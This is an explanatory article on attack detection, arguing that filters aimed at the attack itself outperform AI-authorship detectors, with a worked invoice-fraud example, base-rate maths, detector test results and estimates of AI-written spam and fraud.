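# Detecting Attacks Without Knowing Whether AI Was Used

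## Two questions a detector can ask, and how its mistakes are counted

Attack detection is the branch of computer security that tries to recognise fraud, break-ins and abuse among a much larger volume of ordinary activity. Its tools include spam filters, the intrusion detection systems that watch a company's network, and the checks that banks and social media companies run on accounts. Many of these tools date from a time when attackers were people with limited hours and, often, poor English. Attackers now use large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write fraudulent messages and malicious code, run fake accounts and break into systems. Columbia Engineering reports that AI now writes over half of spam, based on a study that Columbia ran with the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda Networks. The study's lead author said that attackers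 mostly use AI to remove typos and grammatical errors, and that their strategies have changed little.

Defenders can use two broad kinds of detector. An AI-authorship detector classifies a text, image, recording or piece of code as made by AI or not. An AI-agnostic detector looks for the attack itself and gives the same result whether or not the attacker used AI.

### One email, four possibilities

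Suppose an accounts clerk at a building firm opens a message that appears to come from a timber supplier the firm has paid for years. The supplier knows nothing about the message, which is written in clean, polite English. It has an invoice for $48,200 attached, says the supplier has changed banks, and asks for payment into the new account by Friday.

This is business email compromise, a fraud in which someone poses by email as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment or data. The case is invented but ordinary. The FBI's page *Business Email Compromise* describes a fake invoice from a regular vendor with altered details, a fake request for gift cards from a chief executive, and fake wiring instructions from a title company to a homebuyer. The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts the losses for 2025 at $3 billion.

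A filter on the firm's mail server could try to determine whether AI wrote an email (the authorship question) or whether the email is an attempt to steal (the attack question). The answers are independent, so an email about an invoice can have any of the four combinations of answers.

| | Attack | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **AI helped to write it** | A fraudster asks a chatbot for a courteous note about new bank details. A filter that blocks AI writing stops it. | The real supplier's bookkeeper, who is not a native English speaker, has a chatbot tidy a payment reminder. The same filter blocks it: a false alarm. |
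| **A person wrote it alone** | A fraudster types the same note by hand, or copies last year's. The filter lets it through: a missed attack. | The bookkeeper types the reminder. The filter lets it through, as it should. |

The filter in the table always identifies authorship correctly, but it still gets two of the four cells wrong because it detects AI-written text, while the firm wanted to detect attacks. Real tools also make mistakes about authorship, enough that University of Florida researchers (2026) call commercial AI-text detectors "poorly suited" to high-stakes use.

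It is hard to say how much money belongs in the missed-attack cell. CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026) relays an FBI warning that chat generators can quickly produce official-sounding emails from a chief executive telling staff to wire funds. Yet the bureau's 2025 crime report, its first with a section on AI, links only a little over $30 million of business email compromise losses to the technology, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). That is about one per cent of the $3 billion. If that share is accurate, even a perfect authorship filter would not have prevented the other 99 per cent of the losses. But the figure is based on complaints, and the FBI has said that its AI totals may be too low. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reasonably infers that most victims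 can't tell when AI played a part. The true share is unknown but probably well above one per cent.

False alarms are at least as serious a worry, because honest people have ordinary reasons to use AI. OpenAI has held back a tool based on watermarking, which marks a model's text so that software can recognise it later. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the company's stated reason is that the tool might stigmatise groups who rely on AI to improve their writing, such as non-native English speakers.

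The line between the table's two rows is also blurry, because people and AI often write a text together. A message that a fraudster writes and a chatbot spell-checks fits neither row neatly. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) points out that research on AI-text detection has no shared idea of which uses count as harmful. The line between the columns has hard cases too, such as pushy marketing, but the timber invoice is a clear case because the supplier either wants the money in that account or doesn't.

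### How one question slips into the place of the other

A detector that learns from examples will use whatever separates them, and authorship may do that very well, so the detector can end up detecting authorship even if nobody intended it to. *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023) found that fake-news detectors disproportionately labelled AI-written articles as fake, even when the articles were true. The detectors had probably learned to treat the linguistic habits of LLMs as signs of falsehood. Further training on real news paraphrased by an LLM, which belongs in the table's harmless AI-written cell, reduced the bias.

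Detectors learned shortcuts of this kind before chatbots too. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, trained a malware classifier on 10,000 harmless Android apps from the Google Play store and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores. It caught 96 per cent of the malware. When they repeated the experiment with malicious apps that also came from Google Play, it caught 85 per cent. The web address play.google.com was among the five features that counted most towards a harmless verdict, which showed that the classifier had partly learned which store an app came from.

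Studies of human readers can also confuse the two questions. In *SoK*, a review of AI-written phishing (messages that trick people into giving up money, passwords or data), Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) note that user studies often measure only whether people can spot AI authorship, judge a message credible or recognise phishing. Someone can correctly guess that a chatbot wrote the timber email without noticing that it is a fraud, and people who notice the fraud sometimes still click.

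### Counting the mistakes

A detector examines events, such as emails, logins, accounts or requests, and flags some of them. It is right when it flags an attack or passes a harmless event, and wrong when it flags a harmless event or misses an attack. Four measures summarize these outcomes.

*Recall*, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of real attacks that the detector catches. If it flags 80 of 100 fraudulent invoices, its recall is 80 per cent.

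The *false-positive rate* is the share of all harmless events that the detector flags, so the number of attacks doesn't affect it.

The *base rate* is the proportion of examined events that are attacks. It depends on the mail a firm receives, not on the detector, so it can change a great deal when the same detector is moved to another inbox.

*Precision* is the share of flagged events that are real attacks. Whoever reviews the alerts can use it to estimate how many will be worth investigating.

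Precision and recall are easy to confuse, even for specialists. Recall is the probability of an alert given an intrusion, written Pr(A|I) in *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016). Precision is the probability of an intrusion given an alert. *SoK* (2023), a review of intrusion detection in industrial plants, gives the correct formula for precision but pairs it with a verbal definition that describes recall.

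The measures fit together in one formula, an application of Bayes' theorem:

**precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))**

The numerator, recall × base rate, is the proportion of all events that are attacks and set off the alarm. The denominator adds to this the false-positive rate × (1 − base rate), which is the proportion of all events that are harmless but set off the alarm. The denominator is therefore the proportion of all events that set off the alarm, and the fraction is the share of alarms that are real attacks.

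When attacks are rare, (1 − base rate) in the formula is close to one, so false alarms, as a share of all cases, almost equal the false-positive rate. True alarms can't exceed the base rate, because recall can't exceed one. So for even half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate must be about as small as the base rate or smaller, however good the recall. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the field still had no clear understanding of how low a false alarm rate needs to be. Researchers seem to be aware of the problem. In a survey by Arp and colleagues of people who had published on machine learning in security, 77 per cent agreed that the field's papers frequently neglect the base rate.

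Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can stay high even when a detector misses many more attacks. In the Android experiment, recall fell by twelve percentage points, but accuracy fell only from 99.4 to 98.0 per cent, because most of the apps were harmless and the classifier still labelled nearly all of those as harmless.

All of these measures are also used for the authorship question, but with different meanings. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, which compares commercial AI-text detectors, defines the false-positive rate as the proportion of human-written text that a detector wrongly classifies as AI-generated. A vendor's advertised rate of one per cent in that sense does not measure how much harmless mail the tool would block. If a perfect authorship detector were used as an attack filter, its recall would be the share of attacks that AI helped to write, and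 its false-positive rate would be the share of harmless mail that AI helped to write, so both numbers would depend on how much people use AI rather than on the detector's quality.

Some detectors use *anomaly detection*, which flags events that depart from a learned picture of normal activity. Symantec traces the idea to the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, who described building an "activity profile" of normal use over some interval and comparing live events against it. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this step baselining. Anomaly detection needs no examples of AI-assisted attacks, or of any attacks, which is a large part of its appeal here. But it also tests for something other than an attack. An unusual event can be legitimate, as when a supplier changes banks.

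### Content, behaviour and context

These detectors can use three kinds of evidence in the timber email case. A *content signal* lies in the message, such as the wording that presses for payment by Friday. A *behavioural signal* comes from what an actor does. For example, the account that sent the invoice may have sent near-identical ones to forty other firms that morning. A *contextual signal* comes from how an event fits its surroundings. In this case, the supplier has never asked for a change of bank details by email in ten years, and the firm has never paid the new account.

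AI most directly changes a message's content. Chen and colleagues scored messages for combinations of persuasion tactics, such as appeals to authority and friendliness. When people had written the messages, every combination scored higher in phishing than in harmless mail. When AI had written them, only two of 21 clearly did, because for most combinations AI raised the score of harmless mail even more than that of phishing. The team also tested ten phishing detectors, and nine did worse on the AI-written messages than on the human-written ones. The two sets differed in more than authorship, though, so the drop can't be attributed to AI alone.

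Attackers can imitate context too, up to a point. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, researchers started with 7,700 participants' email addresses, collected personal information about them through web searches, and had an LLM write each one a tailored message. The click rate was almost three times that of generic phishing, whether a person or an LLM had written the generic emails. However, a web search will not usually reveal details such as which bank account a building firm paid last March.

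The mix of evidence varies across the four settings that matter here. In *messages*, such as emails, texts, calls and payment requests, all three kinds of evidence are available. In *network intrusions*, the defender mostly sees logins, connections and commands, with little prose from which to guess authorship. *Fake accounts* may each look unremarkable alone but be detectable through their links to one another. In the *use of AI services*, a company such as OpenAI looks for customers who misuse its models. AI is involved in every such event, so the authorship question doesn't arise. The attack question is still hard, because an honest supplier and a fraudster can ask a chatbot for the same polite note about new bank details.

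Security researchers disagree about how much effort to spend on determining whether AI wrote an attack. *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* (Teesside University, 2025) argues that AI-written phishing often omits the suspicious links that older filters rely on, which leaves writing style as a defence. *PhishSigma++* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses relations between an email's parts, which the fraud's purpose keeps the same however the attacker rewords the text. Microsoft's *AI vs. AI* (2025) gives some support to both approaches. It reports that the signals that stopped one apparently AI-assisted phishing campaign were largely unaffected by the attacker's use of AI, but also that AI-generated code often leaves new traces that defenders can use.

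## How often AI-authorship detectors fail

The filter in the timber example always correctly identified whether AI had helped to write an email. Real tools come close to that on some texts and miss nearly all AI writing on others. The University of Florida's *Watching the detectors* (2026) reports how the five most popular commercial detectors performed in tests by Seth Layton, Patrick Traynor and colleagues. The tools missed between 0.3 and 99.6 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged between 0.05 and 68.6 per cent of human-written text.

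### What the tools measure

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. A detector can run the same calculation on a finished text to check how probable its actual tokens were. The usual summary is *perplexity*, which is low when most of the tokens were probable and high when many were improbable. AI text tends to have low perplexity because the model that generated it favoured probable tokens. The simplest detectors set a threshold on perplexity or a closely related measure.

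People write predictable prose too, especially in a second language. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, recounts an experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors from 2023 on 91 English exam essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3 per cent of the essays as AI-written. When the researchers had ChatGPT revise the wording, the average fell to 11.6 per cent, even though the essays now contained some AI writing.

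Some newer methods, called zero-shot detectors because they need no training on labelled examples, make better use of the probabilities. DetectGPT makes many slightly altered versions of a passage. If nearly every alteration makes the passage less probable, the original is at a local peak of the model's probabilities, which is typical of text that the model wrote. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that zero-shot detectors work best when they have access to the model that wrote the text. However, a mail filter can't identify which model a fraudster used.

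*Trained classifiers* learn from large collections of human and AI text. They may learn the peculiarities of a collection instead of signs of authorship, as the Android classifier in the previous section partly learned which app store a program came from. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 30 features of writing style and nearly matched the leaders on one public benchmark, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.97. The classifiers did much worse on text from other domains and other AI models. The most important features also differed between benchmarks, so the classifiers had not found a consistent sign of AI writing.

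A general-purpose chatbot can also act as a detector if someone asks it who wrote a text. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, tested 15 models this way on 1,000 human texts and 15,000 AI texts, most of them 150 to 300 words long. Models from 2023 and early 2024 averaged 52 per cent accuracy, close to chance, because they labelled almost everything human. Models from 2026 averaged 93.7 per cent, and the best reached 99.2 per cent. Text by the newest models was harder to detect, but the gains in detection were larger. Models were not consistently better at recognising their own output than other models' output.

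A *watermark* is a pattern deliberately added to a model's word choices, so detecting it doesn't depend on the model's natural style. In the best-known scheme, software sorts the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before each new word, using a random-looking rule that depends on the previous word, and the model picks green words more often. A person who doesn't know the rule picks green words only by chance. If half the vocabulary is green, a person's 200-word email will contain about 100 green words, give or take seven, so 140 would be very strong evidence of a watermark. But in a 20-word text message, the same proportion is only 14 green words, which about 6 per cent of human messages would reach by chance.

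The watermarking scheme works very well on longer passages if nobody tampers with the text. In a test on news articles, it caught 99.8 per cent of AI text at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. But Sadasivan and colleagues argue that a watermark prevents misuse only if every major model carries one, because otherwise attackers will use a model without it. When they had a second model repeatedly reword watermarked passages of about 300 tokens, the detection rate fell from 99.3 to 9.7 per cent. They also showed that an outsider can learn enough of the hidden pattern to forge it, so that the detector attributes a person's words to the AI.

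### Near-perfect results on plain AI text

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested three commercial detectors in the versions available in June 2026. Pangram is a trained neural classifier, and Originality.ai is also a trained classifier. GPTZero relies on perplexity and on how much perplexity varies through a text.

Epoch's test used 495 human-written passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known writers, split evenly between blogs, fiction and scientific papers. All were written before 2022, so no chatbot could have helped. For the AI passages, Epoch gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro samples of each author's work and had each model write a new piece in the same style. Each model then wrote a second piece on the same topic from a plain prompt of a few words, which gave 297 passages in each condition. A "mixed" verdict, part human and part AI, counted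 as a miss.

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged, of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 (4%) |
| Plain AI passages missed, of 297 | 0 | 2 (1%) | 1 (under 1%) |
| AI imitations of an author missed, of 297 | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |

The three tools performed well. All 19 false alarms came from one of them, and 16 were on fiction. On plain AI text, the three together made three mistakes in 891 verdicts.

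Finding zero false positives in 495 passages does not rule out a rate high enough to matter when screening email. If the true rate were 0.6 per cent, a test of this size would still show no false positives about one time in twenty, and a firm that receives 10,000 emails a day would see 60 false positives a day. The uncertainty is a little larger than this calculation implies because each author supplied five passages, which are not fully independent.

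The imitation results are more worrying for security, since an attacker posing as a supplier would want to sound like the supplier. Counting "mixed" verdicts as catches would cut the misses to 6.1 per cent for Pangram and 8.8 per cent for GPTZero, but imitation was the only evasion Epoch tried, and it was a mild one. Many existing detectors also struggle with *DACTYL* (2025), a collection of AI text that includes passages written from a few examples, according to its abstract.

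### Why other tests went so badly

Tests of AI-authorship detectors differ most in whether anyone tried to hide the AI's part. Layton and colleagues had language models write new versions of about 6,000 papers submitted to leading security conferences before ChatGPT existed. Two of the five detectors did well at first, but after the team made a trivial change to its prompt, those two also became far less reliable.

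Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found an even sharper drop in detection with 642 abstracts of academic papers. They had Gemini 3 Flash write a new abstract from each paper. Pangram missed under 3 per cent of these and GPTZero about 15 per cent. After they ran all the AI versions through a "humaniser", a program people buy to get past detectors, both tools missed at least 96 per cent.

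*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, the 2025 comparison of commercial tools mentioned in the previous section, seems to contradict this. It also tested AI passages that had been run through a humaniser, and Pangram still caught nearly all the long ones and most of the short ones. GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories. The two studies used different humanisers, versions of Pangram and kinds of text, so both results can be right. But a defender who read only the 2025 study would have been badly wrong about the abstracts in 2026. The 2025 study predicts an arms race and recommends regular audits for that reason.

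Disguising AI-written text can lower its quality, though apparently not by much. Sadasivan and colleagues asked people to rate their reworded passages, and the raters gave high marks to 77 per cent for keeping the content and to 89 per cent for grammar. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the humanised abstracts kept their meaning. Turning an abstract into nonsense is an easy way to beat a detector, but it wouldn't help a fraudster, whose message still has to work.

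Detectors can also flag papers whose authors used AI only for honest editing. Karr and colleagues asked Gemini only to improve the prose of existing abstracts, working from the abstract alone. Neither commercial tool had flagged any of the 306 originals from 2013 to 2015. After the edit, Pangram flagged 64 per cent of them and GPTZero 38 per cent. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the shares were 80 and 49 per cent. These flags are correct in that AI changed the wording, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from them that AI wrote the paper. The prompt asked for more than proofreading, so correcting only typos would probably trigger fewer flags.

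Even human editing changes detectors' verdicts. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 openly available detectors, at their standard settings, on 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers and on the versions returned by professional editors. The editing company allowed AI only for catching mechanical errors. On documents from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have been in wide use, four detectors based on simple word statistics flagged at least 99.8 per cent as AI-written. Binoculars, which compares the probabilities that two models assign, flagged almost none. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false-positive rate from 25.2 to 31.6 per cent and lowered MAGE's from 16.7 to 7.6 per cent. If both detectors were measuring authorship, the same human edits shouldn't move their rates in opposite directions.

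Detectors' error rates also vary by genre. In Epoch's test, the detectors missed 24 to 29 per cent of imitated scientific writing but only 1 to 5 per cent of imitated fiction. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 2.1 per cent of recent, unmodified chemistry abstracts and 26.6 per cent of theology abstracts. Some of the theologians may have used AI, so 26.6 per cent isn't a false-positive rate, but it is hard to believe that they used it twelve times as often as chemists. *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems* (Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues, 2026) found considerable numbers of false positives on social media, and the systems flagged liberal political posts more often than conservative ones.

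A detector built for a single genre can do far better. Schnell cites work by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a US admissions test. The detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly and showed no bias against non-native speakers. Schnell explains the contrast with Liang's result by arguing that a validation result holds only for the detector and the kind of texts used in the test. A company could train a detector on its own mail, but it would still need examples of AI-written mail from the models that attackers will use next year.

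The evidence is most reassuring on text length, at least for the best tool. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* included 160 human passages of under 50 words. On these, Pangram's false-positive rate was at most 2.5 per cent in any genre, and GPTZero's was at most 3.3 per cent. Pangram also caught nearly all the short AI passages, except some news items, while GPTZero missed substantially more. Originality.ai rejected some of the passages as too short to judge.

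The last cause is the *threshold*, the score above which a tool calls a text AI-written. With a threshold of 0.5, Originality.ai missed 37 per cent of the passages by Claude Opus 4 in the same study. When the researchers picked the best threshold for each genre, it missed between 0 and 4.4 per cent. The best threshold for novels was 0.0032, so even a passage that scored 0.01 was classed as AI-written. The researchers chose these thresholds using the same passages on which they measured the errors, which makes the tool look slightly better than it is. The larger problem for a defender is that tuning the threshold requires a collection of mail whose authorship is already known.

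Some of Park and colleagues' most extreme figures may also result from where the detectors' thresholds were set. A detector that flags every document at its standard threshold might still score AI text higher than human text, and a better threshold would then make it more useful. The novels example also shows why nobody should read a score as a probability. Schnell notes that "98% AI-generated" may be a rescaled model output, a percentile or an estimated share of sentences. The probability that a message is AI-written also depends on how common AI text is in the mail that the tool examines.

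### A limit on every detector

Better engineering can fix a badly chosen threshold. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that there is also a ceiling that no engineering can raise, and that it depends on how much human and AI writing overlap. Their result is

**AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2**

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

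Total variation distance (*TV*) measures how different two sources of text are. For any set of texts, such as all emails that contain the word "kindly", an AI text has some probability of falling in the set, and so does a human text. TV is the largest gap between those two probabilities for any set. It is 0 if the two sources produce every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both.

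The formula follows from treating a detector with a fixed threshold as the set of texts it flags. Its recall is the probability that an AI text falls in that set, and its false-positive rate is the probability that a human text does. So recall can't exceed 1 or the false-positive rate plus TV, whichever is smaller.

The second step plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. AUROC is the area under that curve. The highest possible curve starts at height TV and rises with slope 1 until it reaches 1. The area under the diagonal is 1/2. Raising the diagonal by TV adds TV to the area, and capping it at 1 removes a triangle with two sides of length TV, which has area TV²/2.

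If TV is 0.5, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. If TV is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68.

Those averages overstate how useful a detector would be as a mail filter, which has to keep false alarms rare. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, recall can't exceed 51 per cent with a TV of 0.5, or 21 per cent with a TV of 0.2. Schnell expresses the limit as an error rate, which can't fall below (1 − TV)/2 when human and AI texts are equally common. That minimum is 25 per cent for a TV of 0.5 and 40 per cent for 0.2.

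Nobody can measure TV directly for real writing, since that would require the probability of every possible text. But a detector's results give a lower bound on it, because recall minus the false-positive rate can never be larger than TV. In Epoch's test, Pangram caught all the plain AI passages and flagged no human ones, so TV must be close to 1 for 500-word passages that 2026 models write from plain prompts. For the imitations, it must be roughly 0.9 or more. The limit TV sets on detection therefore explains little of the trouble that today's detectors have with long, undisguised text.

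For disguised text it's less clear. After Sadasivan and colleagues reworded the AI text, the AUROC of zero-shot detectors fell from 0.965 to 0.252. This is below the 0.5 expected from chance, so the detectors now tended to rank human text as more AI-like than AI text. Reversing their scores would have given an AUROC of 0.748, which means the two kinds of text still differed a good deal. The near-total misses that Karr and colleagues found after humanising could also be a failure of the tools rather than a sign that human and AI abstracts had become the same.

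The long-run argument for pessimism is that attackers can deliberately lower the TV between AI and human text. Sadasivan and colleagues note that attackers can train models to imitate a particular group of people, and give some evidence that more advanced models write more like humans even without such training. Schnell adds that human writing has no single distribution. A lawyer, a schoolchild and a bookkeeper writing in a second language each have a different one, as does each combination of model and prompt. A general-purpose detector has to distinguish even the closest pair, which may be a careful bookkeeper and a chatbot prompted to write like one.

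### Many samples from one writer

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the formula but object to the conclusion that detection is hopeless when TV is small. The formula covers a single text, but a defender often has many texts from the same writer, and small differences add up across them.

A toy case shows how fast the error falls with more messages. Suppose the only useful clue is a habit of phrasing that appears in 60 per cent of AI messages and 40 per cent of human ones, so TV is 0.2. With one message, the best rule is to say "AI" when the habit appears, and it is wrong 40 per cent of the time. With 25 independent messages from one writer, the best rule is to say "AI" when the habit appears in at least 13, and the error falls to about 15 per cent. With 100 messages it is about 2 per cent.

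Chakraborty and colleagues show that TV for *n* independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as *n* grows. The number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows at least in proportion to 1/TV², so if the TV between AI and human writing halves, the defender needs about four times as many messages. Their example is a Twitter account, where a defender can collect all the posts.

The argument assumes that the samples are independent and come from one source. Forty near-identical copies of a fake invoice give a detector hardly more evidence than one copy does. An attacker can also switch between models, or mix their own sentences with a chatbot's. An accounts clerk who gets one email from a stranger has only one sample, while the company that runs the mail service might have thousands, so the reply helps some defenders much more than others. Schnell sees no contradiction between the two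 papers, since one is about making the sources more alike and the other is about collecting more evidence of the difference that remains. He also points out that a longer text can never make the best possible detector worse, but that the formula doesn't guarantee that it will help.

A second reply comes from *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), which proposes that AI companies store everything their models write, so that a detector can search the store for something close to a suspicious text. The paper argues that the limit doesn't apply here, because the search doesn't depend on how AI text differs from human text. That is mathematically right, but in practice the method covers only companies that take part, and storing users' conversations raises privacy problems. Sadasivan and colleagues also found that repeated rewording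 cut this detector's accuracy from 100 per cent to below 60 per cent.

### Voices, video and code

The limit holds for any two sources, so it extends beyond text to real and cloned voices, camera footage and synthetic video, and code written by people and by AI.

Chakraborty and colleagues use the data processing inequality, a standard result which implies that passing samples from both sources through the same process can't increase the total variation distance between them. A phone line compresses real and cloned voices alike, so the best possible detector can't do better on a call than on the clean recordings, and will usually do worse. The same is true of video that a platform has compressed or that someone has filmed off a screen.

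Tests on clean laboratory recordings are therefore a poor guide to fraud calls. Open-source detectors did far worse on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fake images, audio and video that circulated online in 2024, than on older benchmarks. Both generators and detectors have changed since, so this result is evidence of a gap between laboratory and field performance, but it doesn't show how well today's tools perform.

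Code can be hard to attribute because much of it is conventional. A ten-line script that renames files may look much the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. Longer programs leave more room for differences. Traces of the kind that Microsoft found in AI-generated code depend on the model and on how much the attacker cleans up the code, and many legitimate programmers now leave the same traces.

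### What carries over to an invoice email

A fake invoice is short and edited, and its author is trying to avoid detection. No test covered here combined all three conditions with real fraud. The Amazon reviews in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, at about 80 words each, are perhaps the closest in length to the timber email. Pangram's error rates on them were 0.5 per cent or lower with a tuned threshold, which is evidence that a good detector can be accurate on short text. But business emails have less personality than reviews, so error rates on them may be higher.

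Epoch's near-zero miss rate on plain AI text applies only to attackers who have a chatbot write the whole message and send it unedited, as some surely do. But if attackers mostly use AI to correct their English, as the Columbia study found, the best comparison is the light editing that Karr and colleagues tested, where the two commercial tools missed between 20 and 62 per cent of the edited abstracts. For attackers who try to evade detection, the miss rates of 96 per cent and above are a better guide than Epoch's, although they come from one humaniser tested on academic abstracts and can't precisely predict the rate for email.

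The low false-alarm rates carry over better, but only to people who write without AI. When a bookkeeper has a chatbot tidy a payment reminder, the figures on light editing apply again, and they imply that a tool might flag between 38 and 80 per cent of such reminders. That range is the share of edited abstracts from the previous paragraph that were flagged.

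## What a correct AI label would tell a defender

Even if engineers solved every problem in the previous section and a filter correctly labeled every email the building firm received as "AI" or "human", the labels could still be nearly useless against fraud. Their value depends on how often fraudsters and honest senders each use AI.

### Odds before and after the label

A *likelihood ratio* measures how much a signal should change a defender's mind. It is the share of attacks that show the signal divided by the share of harmless events that show it. If AI helped to write 14 per cent of frauds and 5 per cent of honest emails, the likelihood ratio of an AI label is 0.14 / 0.05 = 2.8.

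Bayes' theorem gives a short rule for using this number if the defender works in odds. Here the odds of fraud are the number of frauds for every million honest emails. The prior odds are the odds before anyone looks at the signal, the posterior odds are the odds afterwards, and

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Counting emails shows why the rule works. Suppose a company receives a million emails, 20 of them fraudulent, and AI helped to write 14 per cent of the frauds and 5 per cent of the honest emails. The emails labelled "AI" would then include 2.8 frauds on average and about 50,000 honest emails, or 56 frauds per million honest emails. That is 2.8 times the original 20 per million, because 14 per cent is 2.8 times 5 per cent.

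A perfect AI label almost triples the odds that an email is fraudulent, but a team investigating every labelled email would still go through about 18,000 of them for each fraud it found. It would also miss the 17 or so frauds that people wrote without help. A "human" label lowers the odds only from 20 to about 18 per million.

Even if every fraudster used AI, the ratio couldn't exceed 1 divided by the honest share. If the honest share is 5 per cent, the maximum is 20, which would raise the odds of fraud from 20 to 400 per million, or about one fraud in 2,500 labelled emails. Even odds would require a ratio of 50,000.

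A label with a ratio of 2.8 can leave a defender's decision unchanged even when other evidence has already made fraud fairly likely. Suppose one in ten emails that announce new bank details is a fraud. An AI label would raise the chance of fraud to about 24 per cent, and a "human" label would lower it to about 9 per cent. A clerk who is about to send $48,200 to a new account should phone the supplier in either case.

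This calculation also assumes that the ratio of 2.8 holds for that kind of email, and it may not. The ratio has to come from the kind of mail being filtered. Notices about bank details are formal and awkward to write, so honest bookkeepers may use AI for them more than for other mail.

### How much fraud AI writes

The 14 per cent and Columbia Engineering's figure for spam both come from *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025), which analysed hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. The researchers' main problem was that nobody knows for certain whether a person or an AI wrote any particular email.

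The team used ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to estimate how often detectors wrongly flag malicious emails written by people. People almost certainly wrote the emails sent before then, so any of those that a detector flags is a false positive. The team also generated a varied set of emails with LLMs to test the detectors on known AI text. It then ran three detection methods on the whole collection, and all three showed a steady rise in flagged emails after ChatGPT's release.

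A calibration of this kind can support a lower bound on the share of mail written with AI. Suppose a detector flags 2 per cent of the mail from before ChatGPT and 30 per cent of the mail from some later month. If its false-positive rate has stayed the same, AI must have helped with at least about 29 per cent of the later mail, and with more if the detector misses some AI text. Hao and colleagues used the most precise of their three methods to estimate that AI generated at least 51 per cent of spam and at least 14 per cent of business email compromise emails in April 2025.

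The true shares may have been higher, because the collection holds only emails that Barracuda caught. If AI helps fraud get past filters, the missing emails would include more AI text. Detectors also miss much light editing, as the previous section explained. But the measured shares could also be too high if people have started to write more like chatbots, since detectors would then flag more human text than they did in 2022.

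Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* links the gap between spam and business email compromise to how the attacks work. Spam relies on volume, while business email compromise usually targets one senior person who can approve a payment. The AI-generated emails were more formal than the human ones but no more urgent. Attackers also used AI to write several versions of the same message, which Barracuda compares to marketers testing two versions of an advertisement.

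Newer figures are harder to interpret. Hoxhunt, a company that trains employees to recognise phishing, looked at phishing emails that had passed the filters and that its users then reported. According to Baker and Cartier's *Phishing Trends Report* (2026), 4 per cent of these emails showed signs of AI in November 2025, 56 per cent in December and 40 per cent in January 2026.

Attackers' habits are unlikely to have changed that much in a month. A few mass mailings built from the same template could produce such a jump, and the November sample was smaller than the other two. Unlike the Columbia team, Hoxhunt's analysts looked for surface clues, such as emojis next to the call to action, rounded buttons, and hidden comments in the email's code that label a part "Main Content". An honest company that has a chatbot design its newsletter will leave the same clues. Still, 56 per cent is a useful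 high case. If honest use is 5 per cent, it gives a ratio of 11 and odds of 224 per million, or one fraud in about 4,500 labelled emails.

### How much honest mail AI writes

The 14 per cent is a measurement, but the 5 per cent is an assumption, and probably too low for 2026.

The closest thing to a measurement of AI use in honest mail comes from another email security company, Mimecast, in *How ChatGPT Upended Email* (2024, later updated). Its researchers trained a classifier on about 70,000 human-written emails and 17,000 LLM-generated ones, then applied it to 2,000 emails a month from January 2022 to March 2025. The share classified as AI-written reached as much as 10 per cent in a single month. This is only a rough guide to honest mail in early 2025, because the sample also included malicious mail and some of the 10 per cent may be false positives.

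AI use was more common in other kinds of formal writing. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates that by late 2024 AI had helped write roughly 18 per cent of the text in consumers' complaints about financial companies, up to 24 per cent in corporate press releases, and nearly 14 per cent in United Nations press releases. Growth seemed to have levelled off, although the work notes that text from newer models may have become harder to spot.

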